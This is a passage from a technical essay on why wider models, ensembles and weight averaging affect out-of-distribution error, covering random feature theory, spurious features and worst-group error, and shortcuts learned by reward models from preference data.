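If we drop the constant, set σ²τ to 1 and assume half the variance lies in weak directions (w = 0.5), the expression is 1.5 at m = p, 0.75 at m = 4p and 0.5 at infinite width. Quadrupling the width from m = p therefore gives three quarters of the reduction possible from widening. The limit at infinite width may be higher than 0.5. Hao and colleagues give two example distributions that meet their conditions, and in both of them w approaches 1 as n grows. The expression then falls from 2 at m = p to 1 at infinite width, so widening can at most halve it. Less label noise or a weaker shift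 would reduce both terms.

A falling lower bound does not prove that widening helps, since the actual error could stay well above it. The paper also gives an upper bound with the same p/m term, but with a different constant and extra terms that do not depend on width, one of which grows with the steepness of g. Together, the two bounds would allow the error to be higher at infinite width than at m = p. The proof provides better evidence. It approximates the noise part of the OOD error directly, with one term proportional to 1/m and another that does not change with m, so the noise part falls as width increases. The paper only bounds the bias part from above and does not establish how it changes with width.

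### How noise becomes costly

A linear model shows most of the mechanism. Suppose it is trained on 100 random inputs with 10,000 dimensions, and each dimension has variance 1. Each input then has a squared length of about 10,000, and any two are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in so many dimensions usually are.

If one label is too high by e, the model fits it by adding e/10,000 times that example's input to its coefficients. This raises the prediction for that example by e and hardly affects the other training examples. A new input from the same distribution typically has an inner product of about ±100 with the training input, so its prediction changes by about ±e/100. The effects of the 100 label errors have random signs, so fitting all of them exactly adds a variance of only 100 × σ²/10,000 = 0.01σ² to the new input's prediction.

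Adding δ, with variance s in every direction, leaves the coefficients unchanged, but the shifted input extends further along the directions that hold the noise, which adds 0.01sσ². For s = 1, the total is 0.02σ², which is still small. For s = 100, it is about 1.01σ², roughly as bad as adding a fresh label error to every prediction. With 200 training examples instead of 100, the same shift would add twice as much, because the model would have fitted twice as many label errors.

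Because δ is random and independent of the fitted noise, the contributions from different training examples still have random signs and largely cancel, which limits the damage. An adversary would choose δ so that they add up.

In the random feature model, the noise is in the output weights and has two effects. The first is what remains if we average over every possible hidden unit. Much as in the linear case, the noise makes the output vary along the training inputs. This effect is the same at every width and produces the term w.

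The second effect comes from having only m hidden units. Each unit responds to δ along its own random weight vector, so the fitted noise also affects the output along directions that have nothing to do with the training inputs. These effects are unrelated across units and partly cancel, leaving a combined variance proportional to 1/m, which is the p/m term. Hao and colleagues describe the benefit of width as making the features of different inputs more nearly perpendicular, which is another description of the same cancellation.

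### The size of the shift in the proof

In the linear example, the shift had to reach s = V/n = 10,000/100 = 100 before the noise added as much as σ² to the error. The proof uses a shift of the same size, with variance τV/n in every weak direction. Summed over nearly p weak directions, the variance of δ is about τp/n times the total variance of the training inputs. Since p is at least n⁴, this multiple is at least about τn³. Hao and colleagues' description of the shift as comparable to the input therefore holds only for the largest variance in any one direction.

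The stated limits do not always allow a shift this large. In one of the two example distributions, the variance of the i-th direction is i^(−5/6). The largest weak variance is then of order V/n, and the second limit lets δ have that much variance in all the other weak directions too, so the lower bound holds. The other example has one strong direction and n⁵ − 1 weak ones of similar variance, about V/p each. The second limit then caps δ at about τV/p per weak direction, which is smaller than the proof's choice by a factor of order n⁴. With the permitted shift in the proof's formulas, the noise part of the OOD error goes to zero as n grows. The lower bound therefore needs a further assumption, that the largest weak variance is of order V/n.

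This fits the limit on β that Mallinar and colleagues found for linear regression. In the example with equal weak directions, that limit is about p/n, and the shift in the proof is at that limit. The constant OOD error therefore occurs at the point where over-parameterisation stops protecting the model. A milder shift, such as doubling the variance of every weak direction, would add almost no error from noise to a linear model that overfits benignly.

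### Variances in DomainNet

Hao and colleagues support their assumptions about the shift with measurements on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. They passed the images through a pre-trained ResNet-18 and computed the variances of the features along their principal directions, separately for each style. They then divided the variances for clip art, sketches, infographics and quick line drawings by those for photographs, matching them by rank (largest with largest, second largest with second largest, and so on). The ratios range from roughly 0.6 to 1.5, with notable changes among several of the strongest directions.

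The measurements show that a change of style can affect strong directions, as the assumptions allow, but they are weak evidence for the rest of the model. The calculation compares two ranked lists of variances, so it does not show whether photographs and sketches vary along the same directions or completely different ones. The quick drawings also contradict the model of the shift. Adding an independent δ can never lower any variance in the ranked list, yet some of the drawings' ratios are well below 1. Blurred photographs also lose variance, so the model does not cover them either. A ratio of 1.5 is also far smaller than the shift in the proof, which multiplies the total variance by a huge factor.

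### Averaging several models

An ensemble here is a set of K models with different random first layers, all trained on the same examples, whose outputs are averaged. Hao and colleagues prove that its OOD excess risk is lower than the average of its members' by at least a fraction

C · (1 − 1/K) · (σ²τ·p/m) / U

where C is a constant and U is the upper bound on a single model's OOD error, without its constant. This result compares the ensemble with its members directly, so it does prove an improvement, which the separate bounds on a single model could not.

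The factor 1 − 1/K comes from averaging independent errors. The leaks behind the p/m term depend on each model's own first layer, so averaging K models divides their variance by K. Averaging two models removes half of the variance, and averaging ten removes nine tenths. The error behind the floor comes from the training inputs and their noisy labels, which all the models share, so averaging does not reduce it. The table continues the earlier example, with σ²τ = 1, w = 0.5 and constants dropped.

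| Width of each model | One model | Average of two | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.5 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 2p | 1.0 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4p | 0.75 | 0.625 | 17% |
| 10p | 0.6 | 0.55 | 8% |
| no limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

The average of two models of width p does exactly as well as one model of width 2p. The gain from averaging disappears as p/m goes to zero because very wide models hardly differ from one another.

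Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that, for over-parameterised random feature models without a ridge penalty, an infinite ensemble makes the same prediction as a single infinitely wide model at every input. The equivalence therefore holds under any shift in the input distribution, and it holds approximately with a small ridge penalty. It does not extend to under-parameterised models, where averaging acts like a ridge penalty.

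With a limited number of features, one large model has a slight advantage over an ensemble of smaller ones. In Dern and colleagues' formula for Gaussian random features, the variance caused by the random first layer is proportional to 1/(m − n − 1), where m is the number of features and n the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 8,000 features in total, averaging four models with 2,000 features each gives 1.75 times as much of this variance as one model with all 8,000. With ten times as many features, the ratio is only 1.04. In Dern and colleagues' experiments on house prices, ensembles of three-layer networks did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. In *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues conclude that dividing a fixed number of parameters among more models raises the expected error when the ridge penalty is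 well tuned.

These results are a reason to be cautious about the common practice of using disagreement between ensemble members as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. In the models that Dern and colleagues study, disagreement measures how much the prediction would change if the members were wider, and does not measure errors that all the members make. In the last row of the table, the two models agree perfectly on every shifted input, but both have an error of 0.5.

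### The simulations

Hao and colleagues also ran simulations with 40 training examples, 40 input dimensions and up to about 1,200 features, averaging 500 repetitions at each width. They used two input distributions and two target functions, a linear one and a smooth curve. The label noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, and δ had variance 4 in every direction. Widening reduced the OOD error in all four combinations. Averaging two models also reduced it, but by less as the width grew.

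The theorems predict this pattern, but the simulations are far outside the theorems' conditions. For 40 examples, the assumption p ≥ n⁴ requires 2.56 million input dimensions. With only 40 dimensions, there is no surplus of weak directions to absorb the noise.

The label noise is also much too small to explain the errors. The first input distribution has one direction of variance 1 and 39 of variance 0.25, so V is 10.75. In the proof's scaling, a shift of variance 4 corresponds to τ = 4 × 40/10.75, or about 15. The noise variance is 0.000025, so σ²τ is about 0.0004, and the expression σ²τ(p/m + w) is below 0.001 at every width from p upwards. The plotted losses reach about 140 for the linear target and 60 for the curved one. Dropped constants are unlikely to account for a factor of more than 100,000. On the linear target, the worst models in the plot also do far worse than a model that always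 predicts zero, which has an OOD loss between 4 and 5.

Errors like these are typical of double descent, whose peak is at m = n = 40. The formula of Dern and colleagues shows how the peak can arise without any label noise. The variance caused by the random first layer is

(how poorly the training data determine the prediction at this input) · (squared norm of the infinitely wide solution) / (m − n − 1)

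Fitting the true function is enough to make the norm positive. As the number of features m grows from 60 to 1,200, the divisor m − 41 grows from 19 to 1,159, so the variance falls by a factor of 61. The first factor is larger for shifted inputs because they are longer and ReLU features grow with input length, so the formula also explains why the OOD error is far above the ID error. For the linear target, this variance on shifted inputs is roughly 100/(m − 41), which just above 41 features is the same order of magnitude as the highest losses in the plot.

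The simulations are therefore good evidence that widening and averaging reduce OOD error near the interpolation peak, but they do not test the theorem's mechanism, in which benignly fitted label noise increases error under a shift. Hao and colleagues do not report a run with the label noise set to zero, which would have separated the two explanations. If most of the error remained in such a run, it could not have come from the noise.

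### Averaging models that make different mistakes

Averaging does not remove the error floor because all the members fitted the same noisy labels. Models that learned from different data, or that rely on different features, may gain more from averaging than from extra width.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, studied WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a pre-trained model with those of its fine-tuned version. The averaged model was right on many OOD inputs that both original models got wrong, and these cases contributed significantly to the method's success. They attribute this to feature diversification. Suppose a photograph shows a spotted cow on sand. One model relies on the background and gives "camel" a probability of 0.6 and "cow" 0.4. The other relies on the coat and gives "Dalmatian" 0.6 and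 "cow" 0.4. Averaging the probabilities gives "cow" 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.3, because the spurious features favour different wrong answers while both models give some probability to the right one.

Averaging the outputs of models that are all wrong can give the right answer only when there are at least three possible answers. If two reward models both score the worse of two responses higher, their average score for that response is also higher. Averaging the weights of nonlinear models can correct such an error even with two possible answers, but it is not guaranteed to improve the result.

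Some of the same researchers later analysed the averaging of pre-trained and fine-tuned weights in a linear model, in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They assume that pre-training data vary in a very large number of directions, so that overfitting is benign, but that fine-tuning data vary in only about as many directions as there are examples. Fine-tuning, like the method of Kim and colleagues, fits every new label exactly. Because there are too few directions to spread the noise in those labels thinly, it harms the model even on the fine-tuning task.

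Averaging keeps only a fraction t of the change that fine-tuning made. This multiplies the variance from the new label noise by t², but it also leaves part of the useful correction undone. As a simplified example, suppose that the pre-trained model has an error of 1 on the new task, and that full fine-tuning removes all of it but adds 0.5 from noise. The error of the averaged model is

(1 − t)² + 0.5t²

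which is lowest at t = 2/3, where it is 0.33. Hao, Pan and colleagues prove under their assumptions that a range of values of t just below 1 does better than full fine-tuning on the new task, and that averaging can also lower the combined error on the old and new tasks. The pre-trained model never saw the new labels, so it does not contain their noise. That is why this average can reduce an error that averaging several fine-tuned models would leave in place.

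They also fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses, and tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The table shows the version with a penalty on the size of the weights.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
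| Penalised model averaged with the pre-trained one | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |

Averaging added between 0.12 and 0.29 points to the penalised models. A second penalty, on the distance from the pre-trained weights, gave gains of 0.07 to 0.24. These differences are small for an 80-question test, but all six are positive. For Llama-3-8B, the averaged models also kept more of their general knowledge at a given MT-Bench score. The experiment did not vary model size, so it cannot show whether a larger model would need averaging less.

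## Checking for spurious features that a larger model may exploit

The theorems so far concern a model that learns the right rule from noisy or limited data. If the training data contain a spurious feature, extra parameters can also affect which rule the model learns. Average error may not reveal this, because a classifier that detects grass instead of cows can still be right on most photographs. Researchers therefore measure worst-group error, the model's highest error rate on any subgroup.

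### Wider models under a reweighted objective

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) measured worst-group error across model sizes on two image collections. The task in CelebA is to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people are men, so a model can do well by detecting gender. Waterbirds places cut-out birds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, so a model can do well by detecting the background. The rarest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, each make up about 1% of their training set.

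To make such groups count, Sagawa and colleagues minimised a reweighted objective, which is the average over training examples of

loss / p_g

where p_g is the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group. An example from a group with 1% of the data gets a weight of 100, and one from a group with 50% gets a weight of 2, so every group has the same total weight.

For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18 and trained a classifier on 1 to 10,000 random features of its output. They also built a synthetic dataset and used random features for it. The table gives worst-group test error, with ordinary unweighted training for comparison.

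| Data | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, interpolating models | Ordinary training, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | above 48% |

The best small models did not fully fit their training data. The CelebA network of width 1 misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, and the Waterbirds model with 90 features misclassified 17.7%. Larger models fitted every training example and had lower average error, but they did far worse on the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features in the synthetic data with noise, an over-parameterised model had the lowest worst-group error, so the harm from extra width came from the spurious features.

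### Memorising as few examples as possible

An interpolating model can fit the rare groups by learning the core features, which reflect the true label, and memorising the examples where noise makes those features misleading. It can instead learn the spurious feature and memorise the examples that contradict it. The model memorises an example by using that example's own random details, such as the exact noise in one photograph, to fit it. As with label noise under benign overfitting, this changes the prediction for that example and hardly any other, so memorising the blond men in the training set barely helps the model classify a new photograph of a blond man.

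Each memorised example adds a similar amount to the sum of squared coefficients, so the minimum-norm solution tends to be the one that memorises the fewest. In the synthetic data, 300 of the 3,000 training examples contradict the spurious feature. The core features are so noisy that even the best use of them gives the wrong answer on about 16% of examples, or 480. By this rough count, relying on the spurious feature requires memorising fewer examples. A small model cannot memorise the 300 examples, and the reweighted objective penalises errors on them heavily, so it has to use the core features.

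This account holds only if the majority group is large and the spurious feature is more informative than the core ones. Sagawa and colleagues varied both conditions in the synthetic data. When the groups were balanced, 1,500 examples contradicted the spurious feature, and over-parameterised models had lower worst-group error than every small model. The small models also lost their advantage when the spurious features were noisier than the core ones.

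Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features it can use to memorise examples. With enough noise features, worst-group error is at least 2/3, worse than guessing. Without any, it can be below 1/4. The proof requires that at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the spurious feature, compared with one in ten in the simulation. They also point out that a spurious feature can cause this harm even when it is no less noisy than the core feature, because a true rule that is accurate but complicated may need larger coefficients than a simple shortcut. Preference data may be closer to this case, since length is much easier to compute than quality.

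### Why discarding examples worked better than reweighting them

Reweighting fails in large models because the example weights stop mattering once the model can fit every training example. If an example's score favours the correct label by a large margin z, its logistic loss is about e^(−z). Multiplying that loss by 50 gives 50·e^(−z), or about e^(−(z − 3.9)), so the example needs a margin 3.9 larger to reach the same loss. Without a penalty on the coefficients, all the margins keep growing during training, and a fixed difference of 3.9 becomes negligible. Weighted and unweighted training therefore converge to the same classifier, up to scale. This is the minimum-norm classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

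Subsampling changes the solution the model learns. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples from the larger groups until all four groups were the same size, then trained without weighting the examples. In the synthetic data, this leaves 600 examples. The spurious feature is still wrong on 300 of them, but the core features are now wrong on only about 95, so a model that uses the core features has less to memorise.

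After subsampling, widening the model lowered both average and worst-group error on all three datasets. For CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4% of the training data, yet an over-parameterised model had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3% respectively. Average error was much higher with subsampling than with ordinary training on all the data, which had an average error of 4.6%. Subsampling also required labels for the spurious feature.

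A strong penalty on the coefficients, which stops a large model from fitting every example, also reduced the harm under reweighting. A small model still did best on CelebA and the synthetic data, but larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds. The stronger penalty raised average error.

### Ordinary training and pre-trained models

Developers often don't know which spurious features their data contain, so they cannot reweight or subsample by group. Pham, Chan and colleagues studied this case in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) by training image and language models of many sizes with the ordinary unweighted loss. Larger models rarely had higher worst-group error. On Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, larger pre-trained models did steadily better. Replacing a pre-trained ResNet-18 with a pre-trained ResNet-152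 cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Size made little difference on CelebA, and it neither helped nor hurt when the networks started from random weights.

These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that increasing model size did no harm under ordinary training, because small models already did badly. Without reweighting, rare groups contribute so little to the loss that even a small model relies on the spurious feature. Reweighting gives small models an advantage that disappears as model size increases.

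Pre-training changes what the extra parameters add. In the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, every model used the same ResNet-18, and the added random features contained no new information about birds. When Pham and colleagues widened models in the same way with unweighted training, worst-group error stayed near 50% beyond 1,000 features. A larger pre-trained network may recognise birds more accurately, which would make the core features less noisy, so a model relying on them would have to memorise fewer examples. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they recommend larger pre-trained models when the groups are unknown. When the groups are known, they found that training on whichever group currently has the highest loss usually worked better than ordinary training.

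Developers usually build reward models by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model with an unweighted loss, so the results of Pham and colleagues apply more directly. These results suggest that a larger reward model is unlikely to rely more on a shortcut than a smaller one does, but the smaller one may already rely on it heavily.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

The classifiers above are discriminative: they learn the probability of a label given the input. Ordinary reward models are discriminative too, although generative ones exist. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is under each label, then picks the label that best accounts for it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares the two approaches on five datasets with distribution shift, without using labels for the spurious features. The table gives accuracy, not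 error, and the discriminative figures are for standard training.

| Data | Discriminative, ID | Generative, ID | Discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

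For Camelyon17, the shifted figure is accuracy on slides from a new hospital. For the others, it is accuracy on the worst group.

Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from a pre-trained image encoder, which the discriminative models did not have. With a simple encoder fitted only to the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice that of the discriminative models. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was better, but in-distribution accuracy was 11 points lower.

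Li, Kumar and Pathak's explanation is that once a discriminative model can classify the majority confidently from a spurious feature, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so training on them does little to move the model towards the core features. A generative model keeps learning from the same examples because it has to account for the whole input. Consistent with this, the majority group's gradient (the signal that changes the parameters) on CivilComments quickly vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative one.

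Increasing the size of discriminative models from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 gave no improvement on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW the gains stopped at ResNet-101. These networks were trained from random weights, and the result agrees with Pham and colleagues' findings for such networks. Generative classifiers improved with size on FMoW and CivilComments, both in and out of distribution.

Camelyon17 was the exception, with a generative model doing significantly worse on the new hospital's slides than one 5.5 times smaller. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute this to overfitting on limited training data. A generative objective therefore doesn't guarantee that extra parameters will help. Generative classifiers also aren't always better than discriminative ones. In a linear simulation, the generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, but when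 the core feature was made four times as noisy, it did worse than the discriminative classifier both in and out of distribution.

### Shortcuts in preference data

In preference data, the equivalent of a waterbird on land is a pair in which the shorter or plainer response is better. Such pairs are more common in some datasets than in others. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets of paired answers to questions about images. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID. A model that learned from POVID to choose the shorter answer would be right on about two thirds of POVID pairs and wrong on about two thirds of RLHF-V pairs.

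Reward models can also use style as a shortcut. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) analysed 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues then rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared the choices of four reward models with those of human judges. Averaged over length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward models' preference. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, which the judges also liked. A preference for lists is therefore not always an error. The jargon result suggests that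 a small imbalance in the training data may be enough to give a reward model a strong preference.

The identity of the model that wrote a response can also predict the label. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with PRISM, a dataset of about 58,000 comparisons from 1,400 people, with responses from 21 language models. They trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, so that each comparison was in the training set 20 times and held out 5 times. They measured how much the model memorised a comparison by how much higher its average probability for the recorded choice was when the comparison was in the training set than when it was held out. They trained only about 22.5 million of the base model's 1 billion parameters, but this is still almost 400 per comparison.

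The identity of the responding model was the strongest predictor of what the reward models memorised in PRISM. The reward models generally preferred responses from the models that people liked best. When a less popular model had written the better response, they often got the comparison right only if it had been in the training set. When the same model had written both responses, they did substantially worse, even on training data. Developers use reward models for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, where a single model usually writes all the candidates, so its identity cannot help to rank them.

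A second dataset, COMMUNITY, has responses from only one model. There, the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from raters with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised how the dataset was assembled. The result could also reflect a real difference in what these raters prefer, in which case the labelling rule varies between groups. In both datasets, the reward models also favoured longer and more complex responses on unseen comparisons, including those where people had chosen the simpler one. The reward models trained for three epochs (passes through the data), although accuracy on held-out data was best after one, so they probably memorised more than a typical reward model does.

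The way developers generate preference pairs can make a spurious feature an almost perfect predictor of which response is preferred. Some datasets take every preferred response from one model and every rejected response from another. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can separate preferred from rejected responses in such data by formatting alone, and that length is also an easy shortcut. Almost no pairs contradict these features, so a model that relies on them has hardly any exceptions to memorise.

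Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. The automated search in *UNMASK* (2026) found them in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. In the benchmark's safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared. A reward model that has learned the same shortcut can therefore score well on the benchmark.

Removing one shortcut may create another problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics questions. An older model favoured padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to prevent this, were more likely to rank a correct answer below a wrong one if the correct answer was wordy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting for length can shift the optimisation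 towards the others.

### Shortcuts in reward models of different sizes

Li, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on each of three image datasets and tested them on all three. The 8-billion-parameter models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on held-out POVID pairs and 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

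Most of the in-distribution accuracy did not depend on the images. When Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. In POVID, for example, they found that the rejected answers were standard answers with invented details added, which a model could learn to recognise without the image. Balancing the test pairs by length reduced text-only accuracy only slightly, so length was not the main shortcut.

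Such combinations of features matter because a model that uses them may have fewer labels to memorise than one that follows the true rule. In RLHF-V, always choosing the longer answer contradicts 32% of the labels. In the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, a model that reproduced the researchers' own judgement would contradict 23%. If the RLHF-V labels are about as noisy, a model that used length alone would have to memorise more labels than one that followed the true rule. But the text-only model contradicts only 14.5% of the RLHF-V labels, so a model that combined text patterns could have fewer to memorise. Some of those patterns may be legitimate signs of quality, so the shortcuts alone may predict the labels less well than the text-only model does.

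Li, Wen and colleagues compared models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate overall, but all three sizes did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. More data of the same kind made little difference. Average accuracy on the other datasets was 78.8% after training on 3,000 VLFeedback prompts and 79.3% after training on 79,000, while training on 16,000 POVID prompts gave only 53.9%.

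Changing the weights of the training examples helped more. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a text-only copy alongside the full model and gave each pair the weight

text-only loss / (text-only loss + full model's loss)

Suppose the full model scores two answers equally, so its loss is 0.69. If the text-only copy scores the wrong answer 2 points higher, its loss is 2.13 and the pair's weight is 0.76. If it scores the right answer 2 points higher, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.16. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the text-only copy ranks wrongly. This weighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. At 8 billion, accuracy on the training distribution fell by 1.2 points.

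The larger model gained the most, which seems to conflict with the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, where reweighting failed. The results probably differ because these reward models made only one pass through the data. The weights lose their effect when training continues long after the model has fitted every example.

Fein and colleagues included two reward models from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly, and measured how often its choice agreed with the suggestion. They also measured how strongly the rewards correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models. For comparison, the table also includes an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the research institute Ai2.

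| Measure | Skywork 0.6B | Skywork 8B | Ai2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a wrong suggestion | 43.1% | 23.7% | 58.3% |
| Agreement with a right suggestion | 84.0% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Average correlation with model style | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Within the Skywork pipeline, the larger model was much less likely to agree with a wrong suggestion. The Ai2 model is just as large but agreed with wrong suggestions more often than the smallest Skywork model did, so differences in base model and training can outweigh a thirteenfold difference in size. The correlation with model style hardly changed with size.

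Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their PRISM experiment with a base model of 3 billion parameters instead of 1 billion. The larger reward model memorised slightly more of the training comparisons and did little better on unseen ones. Almost the same features predicted which comparisons it memorised, and the identity of the responding model and the strength of the rater's preference were still among the most important. They caution that the result may not extend to models above 10 billion parameters.

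## Comparing the theory with trained vision and language models

Larger trained networks usually make fewer errors on shifted inputs. Most of this gain is predictable from their higher in-distribution accuracy, though on some datasets higher in-distribution accuracy comes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Few experiments change the number of parameters while keeping everything else the same.

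### A straight line between ID and OOD accuracy

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested lost accuracy on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though, and a straight line predicted each model's new accuracy from its original one (in percent):

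CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so a gain on the original test set came with a larger gain on the new one. The table gives some of the accuracies as error rates.

| Test set and model | Original error | New error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
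| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 | 1.6 |

In better models, the difference between the two errors is smaller but the ratio between them is larger. The random feature formulas gave the same combination for wider models under a hard shift. The models in the table differ in design and training as well as size, so we cannot tell from the table what the extra parameters contributed.

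In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same relation in more than 3,000 trained models and many more kinds of shift. They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the ranges near 0% and 100% (accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% become about 0, 1 and 2). A straight line on this scale explained 99.7% of the variation in OOD accuracy among 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on another rebuilt test set, and 98.4% among 162 satellite-image models tested on images from later years.

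They also varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings within families of CIFAR-10 models. The models moved along the same line, which explained 99% of the variation. Changing the training time or the number of training images also moved models along this line. In these experiments, larger models that were more accurate in distribution were also more accurate out of distribution, but a smaller model with the same in-distribution accuracy would have been about as accurate out of distribution.

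Random feature theory cannot fully explain these lines. Tripuraneni and colleagues derived an exact line for over-parameterised models without a ridge penalty, but it relates squared errors. The line that Miller and colleagues found relates transformed accuracies, and it also fits regularised models and nearest-neighbour classifiers. In addition, many ImageNet networks, including ResNet-18, are not over-parameterised by the rough count of Belkin and colleagues.

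### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two sources of OOD accuracy. They fit a curve β to standard models, which gives the OOD accuracy expected at each ID accuracy, and define

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Suppose a small model has an ID accuracy of 70% and a large one 80%. The ImageNet line above predicts OOD accuracies of 57.5% and 68.6%. If both models score as predicted, the large one is 11.1 points more accurate OOD but has no effective robustness. If the large model instead scores 71%, it has 2.4 points of effective robustness, which its higher ID accuracy does not explain.

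Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models. Changing the architecture did not substantially improve effective robustness, which is accuracy under distribution shift beyond what ID accuracy predicts. Among the most accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 image classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. But more data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points.

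High effective robustness can also come with lower accuracy. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes each model's worst result among neighbouring video frames. Yet for ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average. A developer who wants fewer errors on new inputs should compare OOD accuracy directly, though effective robustness helps explain where a difference comes from.

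### Where higher ID accuracy does not help

The line fits some shifts badly. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise of equal variance to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation in OOD accuracy. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, the line explained 93%. This fits the linear theory, in which noise that adds variance in weak directions affects some models much more than others. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

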